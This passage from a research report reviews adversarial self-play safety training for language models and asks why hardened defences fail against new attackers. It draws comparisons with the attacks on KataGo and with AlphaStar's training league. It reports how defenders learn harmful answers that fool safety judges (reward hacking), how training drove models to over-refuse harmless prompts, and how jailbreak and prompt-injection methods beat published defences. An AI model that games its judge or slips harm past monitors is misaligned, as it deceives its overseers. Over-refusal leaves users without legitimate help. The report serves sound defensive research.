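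Researchers cannot measure ε from a training run, because that would take the best possible attacker and the run contains only the current one. By the end of training, Self-RedTeam's defenders gave harmless responses to their own attackers close to 100% of the time, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that training was heading towards the safe region. Outside attackers succeeded more often. PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt in light of the target's replies, succeeded in 11–19% of test cases on the three trained Qwen models, and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, succeeded in 11–45%.

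Both methods produce single readable prompts that Self-RedTeam's attacker could in principle have written. Different judges scored these tests, so some of the gap may come from disagreement about what counts as harm, but this is unlikely to explain 45%. A third method, X-Teaming, attacks over several conversation turns and succeeded 62–80% of the time. That result is worse for anyone deploying the model but less damaging to the theorem, because Self-RedTeam's game has only one turn.

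### Refusing everything is also an equilibrium

Even a run that did reach equilibrium might produce a useless model. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, point out that the simplified game has more than one equilibrium. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts for which no safe response scores better than a refusal. A defender that refuses everything scores 0 and cannot improve on it, and the attacker cannot push it lower, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. An ideal assistant, which refuses harmful requests and helps with all the others, also scores 0 against this attacker, so the rewards do not favor it over the defender that refuses everything.

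This is consistent with Theorem 1, because a model that refuses everything is safe. It also relies on an attacker that sends only hopeless prompts, whereas half of Self-RedTeam's seeds are harmless. Under the rewards in the table, refusing a harmless prompt earns 2 points less than answering it safely, so constant refusal is not an equilibrium of the game that Liu and colleagues implemented. They similarly treat "must not refuse benign queries" as a limit on the strategies the defender may use.

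Self-play can still teach a model to refuse harmless prompts. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B without private reasoning, it failed on only 2.4% of WildJailbreak's attacks, but the share of harmless, attack-like prompts it answered fell from 98.4% to 52.8%. An overseer who saw only the attack success rate would choose this model over the others they trained. Private reasoning raised the share of harmless prompts answered to 85.2%, and adding training on ordinary conversation raised it to 93.6%. With both measures, a version of the model whose safety training had been removed before the experiment reached only 80.6%.

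### An attacker made from the defender's own weights

In the proof, either side can change its strategy while the other's stays fixed. This is impossible when the two roles share weights, because every update to the defender also changes the attacker. Training may therefore converge to a point that is not a Nash equilibrium of the two-player game.

La Malfa and colleagues argue that sharing weights between the attacker and defender also weakens the attacks. When the defender resists an attack, training makes the safe response more likely and the attack less likely. When an attack succeeds, training both reinforces the attack and suppresses the weakness it exploited. In their account, these changes conflict because they act on the same weights, and the model drifts into what they call self-consistency, where it stops writing attacks that would seriously test its own defence.

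Their derivation shows only that a small defender update changes the attacker's expected reward by an amount that depends on how closely the two gradients align. It does not establish that the effect is large or usually harmful. A large network can also behave very differently under different instructions, and Self-RedTeam gives each role its own instructions. Liu and colleagues also compare each role's rewards only with other rewards from the same role, which they found critical for learning from two opposed signals.

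The experiments are more persuasive. La Malfa and colleagues built a variant called Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), which freezes the original model and trains a small adapter for each role. An adapter is a set of extra weights, in this case about 1–3% of the model's size. They then gave each attacker 100 harmful requests to turn into jailbreaks, with GPT-5.4 as judge. The attack success rates were:

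| Attacker | Defender | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Original model | 18% | 9% |
| ABS | Original model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | ABS | 6% | 6% |
| ABS | Self-RedTeam | 17% | 18% |

The first two rows support using separate adapters, since both attackers face the same opponent and the ABS attacker does about two or three times as well. La Malfa and colleagues also conclude from the last two rows, their cross-play test, that Self-RedTeam's defender is much more permissive. That is harder to accept, because those rows change both the attacker and the defender, and the stronger attacker alone could account for most of the roughly threefold gap.

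On fixed safety tests, ABS's advantage depends on model size. With 3 billion weights, the ABS defender failed on 8.8% of the jailbreaks in the standard HarmBench set, compared with 15.6% for Self-RedTeam. With 7 billion the two tied on that test, and with 14 billion ABS did worse (9.3% against 5.6%). Larger models may have more capacity to keep the two roles separate. ABS also has its own failure mode, in which an adapter sometimes breaks down during training and outputs only exclamation marks.

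### Separate models

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* goes further and trains two complete models, in a system called AdvGame. The paper argues that a model able to write harmful attacks under the right prompt is therefore an unsafe defender. Conversely, a safety-trained model can fail as an attacker. The ordinary Llama-3.1-8B refused to write attacks, so the researchers used a copy with its safety training removed.

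AdvGame also abandons the zero-sum reward. Under that reward, the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, so it can win by provoking gibberish. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for drawing a compliant answer to a harmful request or a deflection of a harmless one. To earn this reward, the attacker has to make the defender misclassify the request.

In each step, the attacker writes two versions of a seed prompt and the defender writes two responses to each. A judge model compares outputs in pairs and picks the better one, and both models learn from these comparisons, as Diao and colleagues' models did. Slow-moving averages of the two models' recent weights generate the prompts and responses, which smooths out sudden changes. The KL penalty gives the game a unique equilibrium, at least for models that can represent any behaviour. This removes the ambiguity between refusing everything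 and helping, but the equilibrium may still be unsafe, and AdvGame has no counterpart to Theorem 1 for it.

AdvGRPO, the system in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also uses separate models. It alternates updates between them every ten steps, with GPT-4.1 as judge. The judge scores attack success, the quality of the attack prompt and the helpfulness of answers to harmless requests. AdvGRPO puts these scores on a common scale before combining them.

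All four systems have trained the same defender, Qwen2.5-7B, so they can be roughly compared. The table gives failure rates on jailbreaks before and after training. Self-RedTeam appears three times because three teams tested it.

| System and where it was tested | Weights | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, its own paper | Shared | 27.8% → 16.1% | 86.4% → 48.9% |
| Self-RedTeam, AdvGame's paper | Shared | 31.6% → 16.8% | 69.6% → 41.1% |
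| Self-RedTeam, the ABS paper | Shared | 23.4% → 15.6% | 89.7% → 72.6% |
| ABS | Two adapters | 23.4% → 15.6% | 89.7% → 75.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion-weight attacker | Separate | 18.8% → 8.1% | 85.9% → 31.7% |
| AdvGame | Separate | 31.6% → 4.7% | 69.6% → 8.5% |

The two systems with separate models did best, but this doesn't show that the separation was the reason. ABS also keeps the roles apart, and it did no better than Self-RedTeam on these two tests.

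AdvGame's ablations are consistent with this. One version kept the separate models and the non-zero-sum reward but used GRPO and a judge that scores responses one at a time, much as Self-RedTeam does. It failed on 14.9% of HarmBench and 22.3% of WildJailbreak. The separate models and non-zero-sum reward may therefore account for much of the gain on WildJailbreak, but almost none of it on HarmBench.

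Other parts of the training method mattered more. Replacing only the pairwise judge in the full system raised failures to 14.1% and 30.8%. Removing the averaged weights raised them to 19.9% and 49.5%. Freezing the attacker, which removes the contest the theory is about, raised them only to 5.1% and 16.6%.

Defenders of Self-RedTeam can also point out that it used much less compute than AdvGame's budget allowed. Its runs took two to four hours on four GPUs (8 to 16 GPU-hours), whereas AdvGame's had a budget of 48 hours on sixteen (up to 768 GPU-hours). None of these papers compares the two systems at equal compute, and none of the comparisons changes only whether weights are shared. Even ABS, the closest comparison, trains only a small fraction of the weights that Self-RedTeam trains.

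A stronger attacker seems to help the defender. With a 14-billion-parameter attacker, AdvGRPO's defender failed on 4.7% of HarmBench and 21.2% of WildJailbreak, compared with 8.1% and 31.7% in the table.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* also reports that its defender answers more harmless requests than Self-RedTeam or AdvGame. On XSTest, which contains innocent prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Linux process, it answered 95.6%, against 82.8% for Self-RedTeam and 81.2% for AdvGame. But the figures for the other two systems come from AdvGame's paper, which used a different judge. The untrained model scored 95.6% in *Learning to Attack and Defend* and 82.4% in AdvGame's paper, so all three systems left compliance roughly unchanged.

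The proof requires an attacker with access to every prompt, and using separate models still does not provide one. All these attackers start from seed prompts and write readable text, and KL penalties keep them close to ordinary language. Liu and colleagues accept that their guarantee covers only attackers under such limits.

An attack called GCG falls outside the guarantee's conditions. It uses the defender's weights to search for strings of characters that may mean nothing to a person. It succeeded against AdvGame's defender 25.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for PAIR. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* deliberately left out such attacks on the grounds that a filter for unnatural text can catch them. That may well be right, but the protection would then come from the filter rather than the equilibrium.

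### When the judge is wrong

Theorem 1 guarantees that the judge will score every response as safe. If the judge misses some kinds of harm, a defender can meet this guarantee and still produce harmful responses of those kinds.

Training also tends to reinforce such errors. When the judge misses a harm, as in the email example, the defender gets a reward for failing. Over many rounds, the defender becomes more likely to give harmful answers in any style that the judge passes, and neither side has an incentive to correct the mistake.

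When the judge wrongly flags harmless answers as harmful, the attacker learns to send prompts that elicit those answers, and the defender learns to avoid giving them. This makes the defender less useful, but the errors show up in the attack success rate, whereas missed harm lowers that rate.

Self-RedTeam has an additional vulnerability because its judge labels the prompt as well as the response. If the attacker disguises a harmful request so well that the judge labels it harmless, then under the rewards in the first table the defender earns 0 for refusing and 2 for a harmful answer that the judge also labels harmless. The attacker's reward for preserving the seed's intent discourages such disguises, since the judge's label no longer matches the seed, but it does not rule them out.

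A safety judge's error rate depends heavily on the text it evaluates. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested several widely used safety judges and found that changing the style of the responses could make a judge miss up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful ones. When they altered responses specifically to deceive the judge, some judges classified every harmful one as safe.

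A 24-point increase in the judge's miss rate can make a defender appear considerably safer than it is. Suppose that 20% of attacks succeed and the judge misses 10% of those successes. Ignoring false alarms, the recorded attack success rate is 18%. If the defender drifts into a style that raises the miss rate to 34%, the recorded rate falls to 13.2%, even though 20% of attacks still succeed.

Closed loops are a bad environment for judges because they change the conditions the judges were validated under. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined how judges perform when the attacks, the model under attack or the type of harm differ from those used in validation. A loop changes the first two by design, since the attacker keeps inventing prompts and the defender keeps changing how it writes. The accuracy of HarmBench's own judge was as low as 45% on responses from Llama-3.1-8B to plain harmful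 requests, and reached 58% on responses from a larger Gemma model. These figures come from some of the harder cases and are not averages, but the cases are not unusual.

Some of the disagreement is about what harm means. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) trained classifiers on the majority vote of seven judges and describes the labels as a blend of different notions of harmfulness. It also reports missed harm separately from overall accuracy, because missing a harmful response is worse than flagging a harmless one. The judge in a self-play loop could have good overall accuracy and still miss a large share of harmful responses.

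Some training runs show signs of judge exploitation. AdvGame's training curves looked better for both attacker and defender with a judge that scored responses one at a time than with the pairwise judge, yet the finished defender failed three times as often on HarmBench. The two judges' scores are not strictly comparable, but reward hacking would produce this pattern. AdvGRPO blocks some loopholes with handwritten rules, which only stop tricks that somebody has noticed. One rule gives the defender zero if it answers an English request mostly in another alphabet, an easy way to slip past the judge. Another gives the attacker's prompt zero if it contains the harmful material itself instead of a request for it.

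Liu and colleagues anticipated the objection that training mostly taught the defenders to score well with their own judge, and they offer decent evidence against it. They trained one defender with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and compared it with the one trained on WildGuard. The Qwen3Guard-trained defender did better on 8 of 11 measures even though WildGuard did the scoring. If the objection were right, the WildGuard-trained defender should have done better. The improvements on HarmBench and WildJailbreak also held when AdvGame's researchers retested Self-RedTeam with GPT-4o as judge.

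AdvGame's paper did not reproduce one of Self-RedTeam's improvements. Liu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B's failures on the "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks fell from 39.0% to 22.2%, but AdvGame's paper reports 36.3% both before and after training. Its evaluation checked for harmful content, whereas the original checked for refusals, so Self-RedTeam may have taught the model to refuse more of these prompts without reducing the number of harmful answers. The two papers may also have tested different saved versions of the model.

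### Training the judge inside the loop

A fixed judge will fall behind if the attacker and defender keep changing, so *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains all three, updating the attacker, then the defender, then the judge. The judge classifies each response, and the defender receives −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a safe answer that offers useful guidance. Theorem 1 assumes this reward structure, including the reward of exactly zero for refusal.

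The judge learns from the prompts and responses that the other two produce. A panel of separate expert models votes on the correct label for each, and training pushes the judge to agree with the majority. On a test set of 3,000 examples, accuracy rose as follows:

| Size of judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 48.2% | 56.2% |
| 8 billion weights | 54.9% | 64.3% |
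| 14 billion weights | 97.0% | 98.2% |

The gains are modest, and the two smaller judges still got more than a third of the labels wrong after training. The largest judge's 98.2% probably overstates its accuracy, because Tan and colleagues labelled each response in the test set in two ways and kept only those on which the labels agreed. This removes many of the ambiguous cases where a judge is most likely to err.

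The defenders also improved, with the 14-billion-weight model's failures on JailbreakBench, another standard test, falling from 31.5% to 4.6% over ten iterations. The experiments also support Liu and colleagues on the variety of attacks. The attacker scored 0.588 on a measure of diversity in the full loop, compared with 0.156 when it trained alone with the same penalty for repetition. Training the attacker alone removed both the learning defender and the learning judge, so the result does not separate their effects.

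The expert panel is now the final authority, and it has the same weaknesses as any other judge. Voting helps if the experts make different mistakes. Three independent experts who each miss 20% of harmful responses would miss 10.4% by majority vote. If they all miss the same 20%, voting changes nothing, and the judge learns to miss those responses too. The attacker and defender then train on the judge's errors in the next round. For this reason, Tan and colleagues warn that errors in a closed loop "may be amplified over iterations" and call for external validation where the stakes are high.

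Retraining the judge also changes the reward, which Theorem 1 assumes is fixed, so a defender that had reached equilibrium under last round's judge may no longer be at equilibrium under this round's. It also makes the recorded success rates hard to compare across rounds. If the rate drops, the defender may have improved or the judge may have become more lenient, and a developer can tell which only by running the old judge on the new responses.

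## Overfitting to the training opponent

Training against only one attacker can produce a weak defender, even if the training loop stabilizes and the judge makes no mistakes. A defender overfits to its training opponent when it resists that opponent's attacks much better than other attacks that someone with the same access and resources could find. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) reports that agents learning alongside each other in simple games overfit in this way, and that the problem got worse as each agent saw less of the game.

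In ordinary overfitting, a model does well on its training examples and worse on new ones from the same source, so developers can catch it by testing on examples held back from training. That test can't catch overfitting to the training opponent if the held-back attacks come from that opponent, because the defender may handle the opponent's new attacks as well as its old ones and still do worse against other attackers.

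Mode collapse is a fault in the attacker that often causes overfitting in the defender. But a defender can also overfit to a varied attacker that leaves whole kinds of attack untried, and it sometimes learns a general lesson from a repetitive attacker. An undertrained defender still loses to its own opponent and would improve with more rounds, while an overfitted defender has little left to learn from that opponent.

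### Measuring the gap

Game theorists measure a defender's weakness by its exploitability, which is how much worse it does against its best possible opponent than the value of the game:

exploitability(D) = v\* − min over A of V(A, D)

Here V(A, D) is defender D's average score against attacker A, and v\* is the score that the best possible defender can guarantee. If the defender scores 1 for each attack it blocks and 0 for each that succeeds, and a perfect defence exists, then v\* is 1 and D's exploitability is the best possible attacker's success rate against D.

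Nobody can compute a defender's exact exploitability, meaning how much the best possible attacker could gain against it, in a large game. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) proposed freezing the defender and training an attacker against it. The attacker's result is a lower bound on the defender's exploitability. In two small games where the exact value could be computed, the paper's neural-network attackers reached 86–97% of it.

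A strong all-round opponent can't replace an attacker trained against the specific defender, because it may exploit only part of the defender's weakness. In a simplified form of poker, a player close to the Nash equilibrium won only 30% of what the best response could have won against a weak agent. An attacker's failure is also weak evidence that a defender is robust. In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker that beat a version of a program saved early in its training but not later versions. They suspected that the attacker never won a game against the later versions and so had no wins to learn from.

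They also point out that a strong chess player with one losing line is as exploitable as a player who always resigns, since the best opponent beats both every time. They therefore suggest recording both how often the attacker won and how much training it needed.

For a red-team loop, the practical measure is:

overfitting gap = success rate of the best new attacker − success rate of the training opponent

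Both attackers must face the same frozen defender, with the same judge and number of attempts. Suppose ten families of attack exist and the training opponent uses seven. The defender blocks 99% of attacks from those seven and 40% from the other three.

| Attacker | Success per attempt | At least one success in five independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Training opponent (seven familiar families) | 1% | 5% |
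| New attacker that draws evenly on all ten | 19% | 64% |
| New attacker that uses only the other three | 60% | 99% |

The defender's failure rate is 1% as measured in the loop but 60% against anyone who finds the other three families, a gap of 59 percentage points. Further training against the same opponent might cut the measured rate tenfold, to 0.1%, but the 60% rate would stay the same.

The training opponent would get far more reward from the missing attack families, but reinforcement learning can only strengthen attacks that the opponent has already tried. If it produces an attack from those families once in a million attempts, a run of 100,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. A KL penalty can make such discoveries even rarer.

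The gap and exploitability measure different things. A defender that fails 60% of the time against every opponent, including the one it trained against, has a gap of zero. It is still a bad defender, but at least its developer knows that.

The gap also depends on which new attackers are counted. The defender in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* failed 11.3% of the time against its own training attacker. It failed more than twice as often against GCG, but slightly less often against each of two outside methods that write readable prompts. The gap is 14 points if GCG is counted and slightly negative if it isn't, so a developer should decide which attackers to count before running the test.

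### The attack on KataGo

The most thorough evidence on overfitting to an opponent comes from Go, a board game in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it, and it plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, so it is in effect a defender that was its own training opponent.

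In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze KataGo and trained a second network to beat it. The attacker had no access to KataGo's weights, but when planning ahead it could query KataGo's network for the likely reply in any position. The attacker started from random weights and would have lost every game to the full program, so it first played early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

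Wang and colleagues' first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search (looking ahead). Training it took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass and end the game when the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues added a rule against passing too early, and the attacker then lost every game. They then trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it used an entirely different method.

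The second attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on high-end home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of games. The papers call this a cyclic attack because of the shape of the stones, but this report calls it a ring attack to avoid confusion with the cyclic games described earlier.

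The attacker is otherwise a poor Go player. It loses to amateurs, and on a public server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. People much weaker than KataGo could copy its method because it is a general plan rather than a memorised sequence of moves, and because KataGo does not detect the danger, which leaves plenty of time to carry the plan out. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the plan from the attacker's games and won 14 out of 15 games against the strongest bot on the server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other people have since beaten several other top programs in the same way. A competent player who had studied the games could therefore exploit a weakness that took more than 2,000 GPU-days of training to find.

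At the end of games against the first attacker, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99.5%, but it won only about 1% of them. The attacker's own network predicted the results almost perfectly, so the positions were not too hard for a neural network to judge. Wang and colleagues think KataGo misjudged them because its self-play games had been very different. When two players share a blind spot, playing each other gives neither a reason to correct it.

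### Three defences and their new attackers

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the retrained program at a modest search setting. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

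Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed this defence for another year and tested two more. They trained new attackers against each finished defender, with these results:

| Defence | New attacker's method | Positions the defender examines per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
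| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Sacrifice trick | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, attacker continued from the loop | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, attacker trained outside the loop | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, second attacker trained outside the loop | 512 | 91% | 9% |
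| Different network architecture | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The hand-made positions protected KataGo from the attack they illustrated. One new attacker found a trick that doesn't involve a ring, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. In February 2024, the developer added examples of this trick and of a newer ring attack to the training data. Tseng and colleagues still beat the May version with a bigger ring.

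The second defence is the closest to automated red teaming. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained the defender until its win rate levelled off, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker to beat the new defender. The final defender lost only a few percent of its games to any of its training opponents. However, attackers trained outside the loop won 81% and 91% of their games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, well above the superhuman threshold of 64. The overfitting gap at that setting is therefore more than 80 percentage points.

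The nine rounds did give some protection. The attacker that won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move won only 4% when it searched 4,096. The undefended program had lost 97% of its games at that higher setting. But the defender became worse at ordinary Go, and the original KataGo beat it in 66% of their games. The search for attacks used 18 times as much compute as the defence.

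The loop's own results could also make a defender look more robust than it was. In three of the rounds, the new attacker did poorly, but the final attacker beat all three of those defenders, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck.

Their third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The ring attack also worked on the new program. The compute figure in the last row looks high because the new program took little compute to train and the attacker inherited most of its training from the original attack. Adapting the attack took less compute than training the new defender.

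People can see that all these ring attacks use the same idea and can easily avoid them, but the defenders seem to have learned each variation separately. In the example with ten families, a person may likewise count ten kinds of attack where the defender has to learn hundreds. An overseer who checks that training covered every named category may therefore still overestimate how much the defender learned.

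Tseng and colleagues found that defending a Go program against any fixed attack takes little compute, and suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make the program fully robust. Their method found attacks too slowly to test this.

### Training against a population

Population training tries to supply that variety by using many opponents instead of one. In Lanctot and colleagues' version, each side keeps every strategy it has learned. The algorithm works out how well each strategy does against each opposing one and uses the results to decide how often each opponent should appear. It then trains a new best response to that mixture and adds it to the collection. An older method that computes exact best responses is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in two-player games, but in the worst case it has to go through every possible strategy first.

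*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested a simpler version against new attackers in two small games. In grid-based laser tag, an attacker needed almost twice as much training to outperform an agent trained against 80 opponents as to outperform one trained by self-play. However, training the agent against 80 opponents took about 80 times as much compute, and attackers that kept training still won eventually. In the other game, training against two opponents protected the agent as well as training against sixteen. Czempin and Gleave attribute the difference between the games to the number of distinct strategies each allows.

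That is a poor return if the developer has to train every extra opponent and the attacker only has to do twice the training. Adding opponents makes more sense when attackers have small budgets or the developer can limit how often they query the system. The opponents in this experiment differed only in their random starting weights, so many of them may have learned much the same thing.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes the "league" that DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy video game StarCraft II. The league has three types of agent. The main agents are the ones that DeepMind wanted to make strong. Main exploiters play only the main agents and look for weaknesses in them. League exploiters look for weaknesses that the whole league shares. The league regularly saves frozen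 copies of all three types, which remain available as opponents.

A main agent plays 35% of its games by self-play and 50% against past versions from the whole league. The last 15% go to past main agents that it can no longer beat and to past exploiters. When it chooses among past versions, the probability of picking an opponent is proportional to

(1 − x)^p

where x is the main agent's chance of beating that opponent and p controls how strongly the choice favours difficult ones. Suppose p is 2 and the agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. It then plays them in about 1%, 23% and 76% of these games. Under an equal split, a rare strategy that beats the agent would be one opponent among hundreds, and the agent could keep a high average while losing to it every time.

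Exploiters do not need to be good players overall. Once a main exploiter beats the main agents often enough, or runs out of time, the league saves a copy and resets the exploiter to its starting weights so that it looks for a new weakness instead of refining the old one. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* reports that AlphaStar learned to plug a gap in a defensive wall with a single unit. Vinyals attributed this to reinforcement learning in general but "especially" to the exploiters.

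In smaller test runs, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Training against past versions also helped. Pure self-play produced nearly as high a rating as a mixture of self-play and past opponents, but the self-play agent's win rate against the past version it did worst against averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixture. The full league produced about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles involving exploiters but only about 200 among main agents alone, so the main agents, which DeepMind kept, were much less prone to cycling than the exploiters that trained them. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

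None of this measured the overfitting gap. AlphaStar played the ranking games under anonymous accounts against changing opponents, and Vinyals and colleagues say these games did not directly test whether someone could learn to exploit it by playing it repeatedly. They did test the main agents on 17 held-out strategies, and the agents improved over time. But they had picked those strategies in advance, which is a weaker test than training a new attacker against the finished agent, the method that beat KataGo.

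Vinyals and colleagues also took the exploiters' declining success as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. That may be right, but success can also decline because the exploiters get too little training. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to rebuild the league with less compute. Exploiters with shortened training could hardly catch up with the main agents, and the problem grew as the run went on, so the exploiters' success would have declined even if the main agents had kept all their weaknesses.

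The league also took a lot of compute, training twelve agents for 44 days on 32 of Google's AI chips each, or about 17,000 chip-days. DeepMind (2019) describes league training as fully automated, which makes it a closed loop, but the agents started from networks trained on 971,000 human games. Vinyals and colleagues found this human data critical to performance, so people supplied much of the variety before the loop began.

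A red-team loop could copy the exploiters fairly directly by regularly training a fresh attacker against the current defender and keeping the attacks that succeed. GPT-Red's population of defenders instead broadens the attacker's experience.

### From board games to language

Go and StarCraft have fixed rules and a limited set of moves, whereas a prompt can contain almost anything. A Go player has at most 361 points to play on, and AlphaStar has about 10^26 possible actions at each step, but a message of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^500 possible forms. If developers cannot cover every attack in Go, they seem to have no hope of covering every attack in language.

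Tseng and colleagues chose Go because they expected it to be an easy case. KataGo is much better than any human, attackers have few moves, and a stronger defence need not make a Go player less useful in the way that refusals make an assistant less useful. They argue that robustness will probably be harder in open-ended applications.

Czempin and Gleave found some direct evidence that letting agents communicate creates weaknesses. In one of their games, attackers could not beat the self-play agents until the researchers added a channel that let players send each other meaningless tokens. The messages had no effect on the game or the rewards, so an ideal player would have ignored them. Attackers learned to exploit the agents when there were 50 or more possible tokens, but not when there were fewer than 25. Text from strangers can confuse a language model in far more ways. Still, this was one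 very simple game, and the number of possible messages is probably a bad guide to the number of attacks that matter, since millions of prompts can express the same trick.

There are also reasons to expect language models to do better than KataGo. An assistant can refuse a suspicious request without understanding how the attack works, whereas a Go player has to find a move that holds up against the opponent's plan. Language models also start by learning from a wide range of human writing, including descriptions of many attacks, while KataGo learned from its own games. Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely cause of the ring weakness. If they are right, a language model's broader initial training should leave it with fewer blind spots of this kind.

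Some recent results are encouraging. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that six adaptive attack methods succeeded against its two trained models only 2.9% and 3.8% of the time on average. That is a good result for small models, but they faced a much lighter test than KataGo did. Successful attacks on one of the models needed a median of 19 search steps, whereas each of Tseng and colleagues' new attackers took at least 1,400 GPU-days of training.

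*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that searches for prompt injections against whatever defence is in place, argues against relying on trained resistance alone. If a developer trains a filter on the attacks this search finds, an attacker can run the search again on the new filter. The systems that held up best in its tests restricted where an agent could get the information it passes to its tools, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. An email assistant built this way might send messages only to addresses its user had supplied, whatever an incoming email told it to do. The attacker can still write anything, but the assistant can take only a limited set of actions, which a developer can check.

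## How hardened language models fare against new attackers

The attackers that beat KataGo trained against a finished defender and kept changing their play until something worked. Researchers have usually given language-model defences an easier test, replaying a fixed list of attacks and counting how many succeed. This static test takes few resources and is easy to repeat, so it is useful for comparing versions of a defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defence responds and adjusts its attacks accordingly.

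The two tests can give different results for the same model. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports two results that Anthropic announced for its model Fable 5. The safeguards blocked every offensive cybersecurity task in tests where nobody tried to evade them. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that had 400 turns and could rewind the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was clearly harder to attack, but the first test alone would have suggested that its safeguards stopped every attack.

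### Why the two tests disagree

A static test estimates an average, the share of listed attacks that work. An adaptive test measures whether an attacker can find at least one attack that works before its budget runs out. Suppose the email assistant from earlier has a filter that blocks 990 of 1,000 known malicious emails, so the static attack success rate is 1%. An attacker now takes a blocked email and keeps rewriting it. If each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

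1 − 0.99^k

which is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500. This attacker learns nothing from its failures. One that could tell which rewrites came close would need fewer attempts.

The list itself is also a problem because its attacks worked against some earlier model, and once they are public, developers can train on them or tune a filter to catch them. Withholding part of the list only partly helps. In Skye and Eam's experiment, where an AI agent repaired a small model's safety training, they counted harmful help in 1 of 663 judgments on questions the agent had never seen, down from 470 before the repair. But the unseen questions came from the same two public collections as the practice questions, and nobody rewrote them after a refusal. The result is good evidence that the repair carried over to similar questions, but little evidence of how the model would fare against a persistent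 attacker. On the unseen questions, the repaired model also wrongly refused harmless requests in 25 of 348 judgments. That was an increase of 7 percentage points from before the repair, which exceeded the limit of 5 that Skye and Eam had set.

Reused attacks now seem to fail against the strongest models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and three judge models voted on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked, and most of the successful attacks came from attackers that revised their prompts in response to the model's replies.

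### Twelve published defences

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of test comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, who took twelve published defences and attacked each one adaptively. Their attackers all repeat the same cycle of proposing attacks, scoring the results, selecting the best and updating the method. They used four versions of it:

- A gradient method uses the model's internal numbers to work out which changes to the text would help.
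- A reinforcement-learning method trains a language model to attack, much as a closed loop does.
- A search method evolves a pool of attacks, with a language model suggesting the mutations.
- Over 500 people attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they expected to work best. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely fooled the judge. These were the results for the automated attackers:

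| Defence | What it does | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text so the model pays more attention to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injections | Every case tested |
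| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injections | 96% |
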